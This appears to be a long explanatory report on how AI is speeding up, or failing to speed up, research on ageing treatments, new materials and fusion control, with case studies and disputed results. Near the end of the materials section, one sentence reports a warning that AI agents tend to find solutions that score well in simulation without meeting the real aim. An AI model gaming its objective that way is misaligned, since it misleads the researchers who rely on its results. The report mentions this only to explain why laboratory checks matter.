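Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) reported that gains in life expectancy had slowed, the ages at which people died had moved closer together, and maximum lifespan had not changed. Olshansky and colleagues think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will survive to 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

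"Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" defines radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, roughly the 20th-century pace. Since 1990 only South Korea and Hong Kong have reached that pace, and only temporarily. Even at that rate, raising life expectancy from 84 to 150 would take 220 years. Amodei also speculates about "escape velocity", where treatments extend life faster than people age, which requires a gain of more than ten years per decade.

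Supporters of life extension criticised the study. Ottsjo, in *Here we go again*, complains that it has no evidence for the claim in its title. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century Still Seems Foolish* makes the better objection that past medicine mostly treated the consequences of ageing, so its record is weak evidence about treatments aimed at the causes.

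But Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible only if medicine cannot markedly slow biological ageing. In Flood's *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, Olshansky describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing. The study therefore weakens Amodei's appeal to the trend much more than his hope for a new kind of treatment.

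### How biological-age clocks work

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable marker of ageing that is "non-Goodhart-able". The term refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. With such a marker, researchers could test a treatment in months and move on to the next.

The leading candidates are biological-age clocks. Most use methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help to control which genes a cell uses and that change with age. To build a clock, researchers measure the tags in samples from many people of known age, then fit an equation such as

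predicted age = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Each m is the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at one site, and software calculates the weights w that predict age best. In 2013 Steve Horvath fitted such a clock to about 8,000 samples. It used 353 sites, and its estimates were typically off by less than four years.

A clock that predicted age perfectly would be useless here, because it would only tell researchers a person's age, which they already know. They are interested in the errors, such as a 50-year-old whose clock reads 57. They trained later clocks on health data to make these errors more informative. PhenoAge and GrimAge use data on who died and when. DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is currently ageing, based on 19 measurements repeated over two decades in about a thousand New Zealanders. These clocks predict illness and death better than the early ones.

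However, changing something that predicts death does not necessarily delay death. Grey hair predicts death too, but dyeing it does not make people live longer. A drug might remove the tags without repairing whatever caused them, or change the mix of cell types in the blood so that the sample looks younger while each cell stays the same.

The CALERIE trial enrolled about 220 healthy adults, some of whom cut their food intake by an average of roughly 12% for two years. One ageing clock, DunedinPACE, showed their ageing slow by 2–3%, but two others, PhenoAge and GrimAge, showed no clear change. Nobody can tell which clock was right without following the participants for decades to see when they die.

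Reprogramming, which returns adult cells to a more youthful state, is a more dangerous example. Full reprogramming turns a skin cell into a stem cell and lowers its clock reading to about zero. Such cells form tumours when researchers inject them into mice. An AI that searched only for treatments with the lowest clock reading could therefore recommend a lethal one.

### What it would take to trust a clock

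An ageing clock needs to be validated like any other surrogate endpoint, by testing whether treatments that improve its reading also lengthen healthy life. Researchers could start by giving mice dozens of treatments, including some known to fail, then recording each animal's clock reading after a few months and its age at death. This would take about three years, and many laboratories could share the work.

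In people, the quickest way to test an ageing clock may be to use blood stored from old trials of heart drugs, where participants' later deaths are on record. If a drug prevented deaths, a good clock should have slowed in the people who took it. AI could speed up this analysis and perhaps find better combinations of measurements. But heart drugs may save lives without affecting ageing, and a clock that works for them could fail for reprogramming.

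New trials are therefore hard to avoid. Researchers designed one called TAME to test metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. It would count several diseases of ageing together, so researchers would not have to wait for enough deaths to measure an effect. Its organisers have spent years looking for funding, a problem that better biology would not solve.

### What AI has added to reprogramming

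In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins, now called the Yamanaka factors, can turn adult mouse cells into stem cells. These proteins are transcription factors, which switch sets of genes on or off. In partial reprogramming, researchers use some or all of them briefly, hoping to make a cell younger without erasing its identity as, say, a liver cell.

The evidence in animals is promising but easy to exaggerate. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that three of the factors increased the remaining lifespan of very old mice by 109%. The untreated mice lived only about nine more weeks, so total lifespan rose by about 7%.

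The natural Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells, convert fewer than 0.1% of cells and take about three weeks. OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, a company that develops treatments for ageing, to improve them. *Accelerating life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a small language model on protein sequences, biological text and structures, and using it to redesign two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4. These two proteins have 830 amino acids between them, which allows around 10^1000 variants, far too many to test.

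More than 30% of the new SOX2 designs outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. Conventional searches usually succeed less than 10% of the time and change only a few amino acids. Nearly half of the KLF4 designs improved on the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. The best combinations raised markers of the stem-cell state more than 50-fold.

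This is a strong result for protein design, and the scientists repeated it in cells from several donors. It is less direct evidence about ageing, because the markers show how far cells have gone towards becoming stem cells, and a treatment inside the body must not turn cells into stem cells. In a separate test of how well cells dealt with DNA damage, OpenAI reports that one new mixture did better than the natural proteins, but the p-value of 0.04 is fairly weak evidence. All the tests used cells in a dish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in Retro.

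NewLimit uses AI to look for new combinations of factors instead of redesigning the proteins. NewLimit's *2026 May // June Progress Update* (2026) puts the number of plausible combinations above 10^16. The company tested more than 4,000 combinations in May and June 2025, according to its *May // June 2025* (2025). NewLimit's AI system, Ambrosia, predicts how an old cell would respond to a combination. The company then tests the best candidates in the laboratory and uses the results to improve the next predictions.

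Letting AI choose the experiments increased the number of successful combinations by more than 60%. NewLimit's *2025 Year in Review* reports more than twice as many discoveries per dollar. In 2026, a version of the AI trained on several cell types performed as well on blood vessel cells as an older version, using a third as much data from those cells. These gains are useful but well short of tenfold.

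The 2026 figures also show why researchers need to test function as well as appearance. In two months NewLimit found 19 combinations that made old liver cells look young and four that restored their function. For cells that line blood vessels, it found 43 that made them look young and five that restored function. Some of the others may still be awaiting tests, and NewLimit found that cells that looked younger tended to work better. But a search that tested only appearance would probably accept many combinations that do little to improve function.

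NewLimit's first candidate medicine acts on the liver. After drinking alcohol, untreated old animals slept for many hours, while treated ones behaved more like young animals. According to BioSpace's *NewLimit snags $435M after seeing age reversal in human liver cells*, the company has raised $435 million and plans a human trial in 2027, although it first expected to need more than a decade. It also had to learn to make far more of the medicine, because early experiments use less than a milligram and the trial will need over a gram.

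### The first trials in people

Partial reprogramming reached its first patient in June 2026. Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, is testing a gene therapy called ER-100 for glaucoma, which damages the nerve between the eye and the brain. A virus carries the genes for three of the Yamanaka factors into cells at the back of the eye. As Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first*, the genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can stop the treatment if something goes wrong, with cancer the main fear.

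The eye is a sensible place to start, since side effects there are less likely to kill and doctors can measure vision within weeks. The company reported its first results in October. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three people and that two showed early signs of better vision. All three had received the lowest dose, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026).

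The measurements come from day 56, the end of the planned course of doxycycline, so they cannot show whether the improvement lasts. Visual field test results also vary from day to day, and patients tend to do better with practice. The result is weak evidence that the therapy works, because it comes from three patients with no untreated group for comparison, but it makes trying a higher dose more reasonable.

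Even this small trial is slow. Doctors watch the first patient at each new dose for 28 days before they treat anyone else at that dose, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People with Glaucoma or Non-arteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*. They plan to treat up to 18 people and follow them for as long as five years. The promising mouse experiments that led to the trial date from 2020, six years before the first patient.

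Pete Williams, who studies nerve damage in the eye, told Ledford that restoring vision would not settle whether the cells are truly younger or whether the method could lengthen life. Life Biosciences says it is tackling one age-related disease at a time. It has little choice, because the FDA does not treat ageing as a medical target, as *Life Bio's Trial* (2026) explains.

Other companies also test their drugs against single diseases or risk factors. In 2025, Retro gave the first dose of RTR242, a pill meant to restart the recycling of waste inside cells. Retro Biosciences (2026) says this came 15 months after it chose which disease to treat. BioAge's BGE-102 blocks a protein that drives inflammation. In a trial that included people with obesity, it lowered markers of inflammation in the blood within three weeks, according to *BioAge Reports Positive Phase 1 Data for BGE-102*. The company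 planned a 2026 Phase II trial on heart disease risk.

Earlier drugs that did well in animals have disappointed in people. Senolytics, which kill worn-out cells that build up with age, improve the health of old mice. But in 2020 Unity Biotechnology found that its first senolytic relieved arthritic knees no better than a placebo. Rapamycin, the best-supported drug in mice, has had only small trials against ageing in people. One lasted about a year and enrolled just over a hundred volunteers. The drug did not reduce belly fat, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. Fight Aging!'s *Retro Biosciences Starts a Safety Trial for an Autophagy Promoter* points out that rapamycin is cheap and has been available for decades, yet its effect on the pace of human ageing is still unknown.

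## Materials discovery: from predicted compound to usable product

If abundant machine intelligence greatly speeds up any laboratory science, materials science is a good candidate, because its experiments can be quick. A chemist can mix two powders, bake them overnight and X-ray the result the next day, without recruiting patients or seeking ethics approval. Testing a treatment for ageing, by contrast, can take decades.

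Developing a new compound into a product takes several steps. Researchers propose which elements to combine and how to arrange their atoms, then calculate whether that arrangement would be stable and what it might be useful for. A laboratory has to make the compound and confirm that it is the intended one. Device tests and large-scale production come after that. AI has made the proposals and calculations far faster, and robots have begun to take over the laboratory work. There is much less evidence about how AI affects device testing and production.

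### What "stable" means

A compound is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other substances. Its stability therefore depends on the energies of the alternatives as well as its own. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom relative to the separate elements. The atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture, half in pure A and half in AB, with an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.6 eV per atom, it is stable. If it has an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it will tend to split into the mixture.

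energy above the hull = energy of the compound − energy of the best competing mixture

The hull is the boundary formed by the lowest-energy compounds and mixtures at each composition. Stable compounds lie on it, and the unstable version of A₃B lies 0.05 eV, or 50 meV, above it. Finding a new stable compound lowers the hull and can show that other compounds thought to be stable are not.

Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of electrons. A small error in a compound's energy can move it from one side of the hull to the other, so a model can predict energies well on average and still predict stability poorly. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) designed the tests in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* to expose this mismatch.

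A compound above the hull can still be viable. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite, but it turns into graphite too slowly to notice. About half of the crystals in the main database of experimental structures lie above the hull, and 90% of those are within 67 meV per atom of it.

### GNoME and its 381,000 candidates

GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind, did the most to raise expectations. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that "could power future technologies".

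GNoME predicts a crystal's energy much faster than DFT can calculate it. The DeepMind team created candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to discard the unpromising ones. They ran DFT on the rest, added the results to GNoME's training data and repeated the process. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 6% of the selected structures were stable according to DFT at first, but more than 80% were after six rounds.

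| GNoME's count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Structures more stable than any mixture of previously known compounds |
| 381,000 | Structures still on the hull after competing with one another |
| 736 | Structures that matched crystals made independently by experimenters |

GNoME's 381,000 predictions raised the number of known crystals calculated to be stable from 48,000 to 421,000. Experimenters made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted, without its help. These matches are good evidence that its predictions can be right, but not that it led anyone to a new material.

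In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined parts of the database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Around 11% of the stable structures contain radioactive elements such as actinium, plutonium or promethium. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, which makes it too scarce for products such as batteries. One entry combines two metal atoms with thirty fluorine atoms and contains many fluorine molecules, unlike any known fluoride.

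The most common problem is that a predicted compound can look new and orderly when it is really a variation on a known, disordered one. Terbium and samarium ions, for example, have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would share the same positions at random. Heat favours this disorder, but standard DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero and give every atom a fixed place. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each.

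Ten is a small sample, but if only 70% of the entries had such close relatives, the chance of all ten having one would be less than 3%. A new composition in a known structure is a much smaller achievement than readers would expect from the headline number, but it can still be valuable, since chemists often improve a material by replacing a little of one element with another.

GNoME may be more useful as a guide to which compounds will compete to form than as a list of compounds to make. Aykol (2024) of Google DeepMind describes how chemists used GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide experiments that produced new chlorides containing four elements.

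### Designing backwards from a property

Screening can only find materials that are already on a list, whereas generative models start with a desired property and propose structures that should have it. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft model that works much like an AI image generator. Its developers scrambled about 608,000 crystals in small steps, changing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating unit, then trained a network to reverse the steps. The trained network can gradually turn a random jumble of atoms into a plausible crystal.

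The developers steer MatterGen by training it further on crystals labelled with a property such as bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed. Steel has a bulk modulus of about 160 gigapascals (GPa) and diamond about 440. With only 5,000 labelled examples and a limit of 180 DFT calculations, MatterGen found 106 new structures with a predicted bulk modulus above 400 GPa. Screening existing candidates under the same limit found 40.

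The laboratory test was much smaller. Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values. Software filters reduced these to 75, experts chose four, and chemists managed to make one, a tantalum chromium oxide. The target was 200 GPa, and four measurements averaged 158 GPa, with a high of 169. Zeni and colleagues describe the result as within 20% of the target, which is true of the highest measurement but not quite of the average. They have a reason to use the highest, because gaps in a powder sample can make it seem softer than it is.

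The compound also turned out not to be new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the X-ray data and found the same disordered structure that chemists first reported in 1971, with slightly different proportions of the two metals. The older compound was in MatterGen's training data, and its stiffness, 181 GPa, is higher than that of the compound the team made. Zeni and colleagues had written software to detect disordered versions of known compounds, but it did not detect this one.

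Apart from some iron oxides, Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, so this may be an unlucky case. The simulated results still suggest that the model can target a chosen property, but the single laboratory result is no evidence that it can find new materials people would want.

### Why some stable compounds cannot be made

Chemists make many inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Atoms move slowly through solids, so the first compound to form may use up the ingredients and prevent the intended one from forming, even if the intended one has the lowest energy.

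*Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) compares two oxides that are almost equally close to the hull, LaNb₃O₉ at 31 meV per atom and LaGaO₃ at 33. Chemists have made both, but competing reactions are a much bigger problem for LaNb₃O₉, because its usual ingredients release more energy by forming another compound, LaNbO₄. The team's score for each recipe combines the energy released in making the target with the tendency to make by-products instead, and a lower score is better. LaGaO₃ scores 40 meV per atom and LaNb₃O₉ scores 102. Of the successful published recipes the team analysed, 92% score below 100.

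They then applied these limits to 2,673 oxides proposed by a generative model. About 60% were more than 100 meV above the hull. Of the rest, about 60% had no recipe scoring below 100. About one in six passed both tests, and those might still not form in a furnace.

Other researchers have trained AI models to predict directly whether a compound can be made. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four of these models and found that they generally predicted too often that a compound could be made. The models are trained on many successes but very few failures, because chemists seldom publish recipes that did not work, and better reasoning cannot recover results that nobody recorded.

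A compound that chemists can make may still be useless. It might conduct electricity too poorly, fall apart in damp air or need an element that costs too much. Chemists have catalogued about 200,000 inorganic crystals, and industry uses only a small fraction of them.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory uses software to choose experiments and robots to run them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a loop in which the software represents what is known so far, selects the next experiment and turns it into instructions for the robots. The robots run the experiment, the software analyses the data, and the cycle repeats.

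The selection step usually relies on Bayesian optimisation, according to *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026). The software fits a simple statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the outcome of each possible experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule picks the experiment with the highest value of

predicted result + k × uncertainty

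where k sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose the model expects a film baked at 600 °C to score 70 for quality, give or take 5, and one baked at 700 °C to score 60, give or take 20. With k equal to 1, the totals are 75 and 80, so the laboratory tries 700 °C. It might get a better film, and it will learn more either way.

This reduces the number of experiments, but each choice still depends on earlier results. A laboratory can reduce this dependence by running several experiments in each round, but it then has to choose some of them with less information. Mistakes are also more serious than they are on a computer, because a wrong command can ruin scarce materials or break equipment.

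### The A-Lab

The best-known self-driving laboratory for materials is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version reports 36 out of 57 and no longer describes them as novel.

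The team chose targets that DFT predicted to be on or very near the hull and that should survive in air. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients based on recipes for similar compounds, and a second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it. Software then compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target.

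If the target made up less than half of the product, another program looked for a better route. For example, the reaction to make one calcium iron phosphate kept stalling because the ingredients first formed two other compounds, and turning those into the target could release only 8 meV per atom. The program found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom to drive the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

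The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them worked. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds it made, and the lab made the other six by learning from its failed attempts.

The stability calculations don't account for how slowly a compound may form. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab clearly failed to make, 16 were predicted to be stable, and the team attributed 11 of the failures to slow reactions. People then reground the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets. Chemists do this routinely, but the A-Lab's software could not try it.

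At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would take about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's 381,000 stable structures, and a hundred laboratories would take about three. Being able to buy more furnaces is an advantage over medicine, where the number of patients limits research on a rare disease. But nobody would want to make most of those compounds, so choosing well would save more than building a hundred laboratories.

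### The dispute over what the A-Lab had made

In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined all 43 claimed successes, 41 fully autonomous and two with human help, and argued that most of the X-ray patterns had been misread. About two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had misidentified as new, ordered ones. Others looked like mixtures of known compounds, and a few were correctly identified, but other chemists had already reported them.

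The underlying mistake was to look only for signs of the target compound. If a known compound explains the X-ray pattern equally well, there is no reason to conclude that a new one has formed. Elements with similar numbers of electrons are also hard to distinguish with X-rays, so even a good match may not show which compound formed.

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. They count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, which is reasonable for judging whether a robot can follow a recipe but not for judging whether the product is new.

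The A-Lab is therefore still good evidence that robots can do routine powder chemistry around the clock, but not that they can discover dozens of materials in a fortnight. The experiments took 17 days, and correcting the published account of their results took another 26 months. Much of that delay was argument and peer review, which AI could shorten, but determining what some of the samples contain would require other kinds of measurement.

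### What newer systems can do

Later laboratories can handle more kinds of material. The A-Lab worked in open air, which ruled out many compounds that matter for batteries. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a system that makes air-sensitive lithium compounds and uses language-model agents to reason about the results. These compounds belong to a family that could replace the flammable liquid in lithium-ion batteries.

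Language models can also explain what a laboratory has learned, whereas a conventional optimiser may find the best temperature without explaining why it works. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had agents write and revise an explanation of how temperature affects the growth of a thin film. In 18 experiments, the system found an abrupt threshold for crystals to form and a narrow range of 650 to 690 °C in which they grew best. The film was lithium cobalt oxide, which has been used in commercial batteries since 1991, so the study tested the method and did not search for a new material.

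Progress is easier to see on the computing side. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) reports that agents can run a complex kind of materials simulation from start to finish, which lets non-specialist scientists use it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether general-purpose AI models can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers could use to stack memory on top of processors without overheating. All seven models tested found new candidates by calculation, and the best averaged four per run, but only one of the candidates had a plausible route for making it.

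*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* offers a possible reason for such gaps, warning that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without achieving the real aim. Laboratory testing can catch these solutions if it is quick and cheap enough to use often.

Periodic Labs, a US start-up built around this idea, was founded by Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led the work on GNoME. Fedus argues, according to the headline of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), that AI should go to the laboratory after mathematics. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company called intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" and promised automated laboratories that will also record failed experiments. Those records would supply the data that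 Schlesinger and colleagues found missing. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the first laboratory makes powders, and the main goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures. So far, the company is stronger evidence that investors and researchers believe in this approach than that AI can make discoveries with it.

Lila Sciences, based in Massachusetts, has similar plans for biology, chemistry and materials. When it launched publicly in March 2025, it said its AI had found catalysts for making hydrogen from water without scarce platinum-group metals, and that the search had taken months instead of years. This would be a useful result, but a commercial catalyst has to keep working for tens of thousands of hours, and a search of a few months is too short to test that.

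Physical steps can also become much faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one automated platform that reportedly cut sintering, the heating that fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to ten minutes. That is 12 to 36 times faster, a gain that more thinking alone would not produce, though the method may not suit every material. Reliability is harder to improve. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night, with students still on call to fix problems.

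### The productivity study that MIT disowned

For about six months, the strongest evidence that AI made materials research more productive seemed to be a November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT. It described an experiment on 1,018 scientists at a large US company. Those with access to an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

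In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave few details, citing student privacy, but said the author was no longer at the university. The figures should therefore carry no weight, even as a rough guide, and the paper provides no evidence either way on whether AI helps.

The remaining evidence covers separate steps. GNoME made the search for stable structures far more efficient, MatterGen found more than twice as many stiff candidates as screening did, and the A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day. None of these figures measures how many more useful materials a company gets for its money. The disowned paper attracted so much attention partly because it claimed to follow ideas through to products, which is difficult to do.

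### From idea to product: lithium iron phosphate

The battery material lithium iron phosphate shows how long the whole process can take. By 1989 Arumugam Manthiram and John Goodenough at the University of Texas had found that adding sulphate groups to an iron compound raised its voltage in a battery. This suggested that cheap iron could replace expensive cobalt if chemists found the right structure. In 1996 Akshaya Padhi, working with Goodenough, found that lithium could move in and out of lithium iron phosphate repeatedly, as a rechargeable battery requires.

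The new material conducted electricity so badly that a battery could use only part of its capacity, and only if drained slowly. Researchers in Canada solved most of this problem by coating the particles with carbon, and by 2001 a test cell could reach about 90% of the theoretical capacity at a practical speed. A123 Systems was founded in Massachusetts the same year, and its lithium iron phosphate cells reached shops in 2006, inside cordless power tools.

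| Stage | Years | Time taken | What more thinking might have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the voltage idea to the right compound | 1989–1996 | 7 years | Nearly all of it |
| From the first cells to good performance | 1996–2001 | 5 years | Perhaps half, through fewer failed attempts |
| From a new company to a product in shops | 2001–2006 | 5 years | Some planning and process design |

AI would have helped most in the first stage. Lithium iron phosphate occurs naturally as a mineral, which geologists had described in the 1830s, and a modern computer could estimate the voltage of every known iron compound within days. This history also fits Cheetham and Seshadri's view that most breakthroughs, including lithium-ion batteries, have come from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. Predicting the properties of the 200,000 crystals already in the catalogue could be more useful than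 adding another 381,000.

Suppose AI had cut the first stage from seven years to six months, the second from five years to two, and the third from five years to four. The product would have arrived after six and a half years instead of 17, which is 2.6 times as fast. These savings are guesses, but for the product to arrive ten times as fast, the whole process, including setting up production, would have had to take 20 months.

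### Testing and production

Lifetime tests are the hardest part to speed up. If a battery cell takes two hours to charge and two to discharge, 3,000 cycles take 500 days. Engineers can charge the cell faster or raise the temperature, but it may then fail for reasons that would not arise in normal use.

AI can reduce this wait when it has suitable data. In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues predicted how many cycles lithium iron phosphate cells would last from their first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. Like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, the early data stood in for the final outcome and might not predict it reliably in new cases. The team had based its predictions on similar cells that it ran until they wore out. Cells made from a new material might fail differently, so researchers would first have to run some of those until they wore out too.

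Large-scale production causes problems that do not appear when a lab makes a few grams of powder. A large furnace heats unevenly, industrial ingredients contain impurities, and a slightly flawed batch can ruin thousands of devices. AI could help design the process and find faults sooner, but engineers still have to run full-size batches to learn what goes wrong.

Even materials designed largely by computer have needed this work. The US company QuesTek used calculations to design Ferrium S53, a strong stainless steel for aircraft landing gear, to replace a steel that needed a toxic cadmium coating. It first flew on a US Air Force jet in December 2010, about a decade after the project began. Much of that time went into casting large ingots and testing samples from them, because an aircraft designer needs to know how strong the weakest batch will be.

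## Energy technology: design, demonstration and construction

Energy technology improves in three ways. Engineers invent better designs, manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply, and builders put up more power stations, batteries and power lines. Design is mostly cognitive labour, apart from building and testing prototypes. Cheaper manufacturing takes both thinking and practice in factories. Construction takes some planning but depends mainly on land, workers, equipment and permission.

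Solar power already works well, so its progress now comes mainly from manufacturing and construction. Fusion still needs design, demonstration and construction, which makes it a good test of how much AI could speed up the development of a new energy source.

### How a fusion machine produces energy

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures above 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. A tokamak, the most studied kind of fusion machine, uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring, away from the walls.

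Heat leaks out of the plasma all the time. Physicists describe how well a machine keeps it in with

confinement time = heat stored in the plasma ÷ rate of heat loss

A plasma that stores 300 megajoules (MJ) and loses 100 megawatts (MW) has a confinement time of three seconds. The better the confinement, the less heat operators have to add. The energy gain, Q, compares what they get with what they add:

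Q = fusion power ÷ heating power supplied from outside

About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and helps heat it, while neutrons carry the rest into the walls. At a Q of 5, the plasma therefore gets as much heat from fusion as from the heaters.

A power station needs a Q well above 1. Suppose half of the electricity that the heaters use ends up as heat in the plasma, and turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. For every megawatt of heat added to the plasma, the heaters use 2 MW of electricity and the turbines generate 0.4 × (Q + 1) MW, so the station breaks even at a Q of 4. At a Q of 10, the heaters use almost half of the station's electricity, and cooling the magnets takes more.

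The only machine to have passed a Q of 1 uses lasers instead of magnets. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid. Kaufman reports in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* that the facility has repeated this 11 times, while none of the more than 150 tokamaks built since the 1960s has passed a Q of 1.

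### What AI has done for plasma control

The plasma in a tokamak can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so computers adjust the magnets continuously. Engineers traditionally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and redo much of this work for each new shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network. They trained it by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it when the plasma reached the shape they wanted. They then ran it without further adjustment on TCV, a small tokamak in Switzerland. A conventional controller started the plasma, and the network then took over all 19 magnetic coils, sending new commands 10,000 times a second.

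In the main test, the plasma's edge was off by 0.75 cm on average, well within the 2 cm the team had aimed for. The network also produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but with much more work, so the main gain was in engineers' time. The method depended on a good simulator, and the team had to train the network to avoid conditions the simulator was known to represent badly.

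Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tackled a harder problem on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. Higher pressure means more fusion, but it can also tear the magnetic structure that holds the plasma. The plasma may then collapse, and in a large machine a few collapses could cause permanent damage. The team first trained a model on earlier experiments to predict the risk of tearing. They then trained a controller with this reward:

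reward = plasma pressure, if the predicted risk is below a limit k

reward = k − predicted risk, otherwise

The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure as far as it could without exceeding the limit. Under conventional control, one plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. With k set to 0.5 or 0.7, the AI sustained the plasma until the planned end of the run. With the most cautious setting, 0.2, the run failed after 5.5 seconds. The controller had already cut the heating to the minimum that operators allowed, so it could not cut it further when the risk rose. Its training had not included that minimum. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and a few runs cannot show how often the method would prevent a collapse.

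*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) notes that most AI controllers had been stand-alone demonstrations, and describes a common system that its developers used for five experiments. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), Choi, Nam and Seo trained a controller for a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. The controller still worked when they changed the physics model, but they tested it only in simulation and did not model delays in the magnets and heaters.

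Training took 4,000 simulated runs. A real tokamak doing 25 runs a day would need 160 days to complete them, so simulation saves a great deal of time once a machine exists, though it helps much less with building one.

### SPARC and the work that remains

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company founded in 2018 by researchers from MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its main advantage is its strong magnets, which allow it to be much smaller than ITER. For a given shape and a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER, so the same volume can produce up to 28 times as much power.

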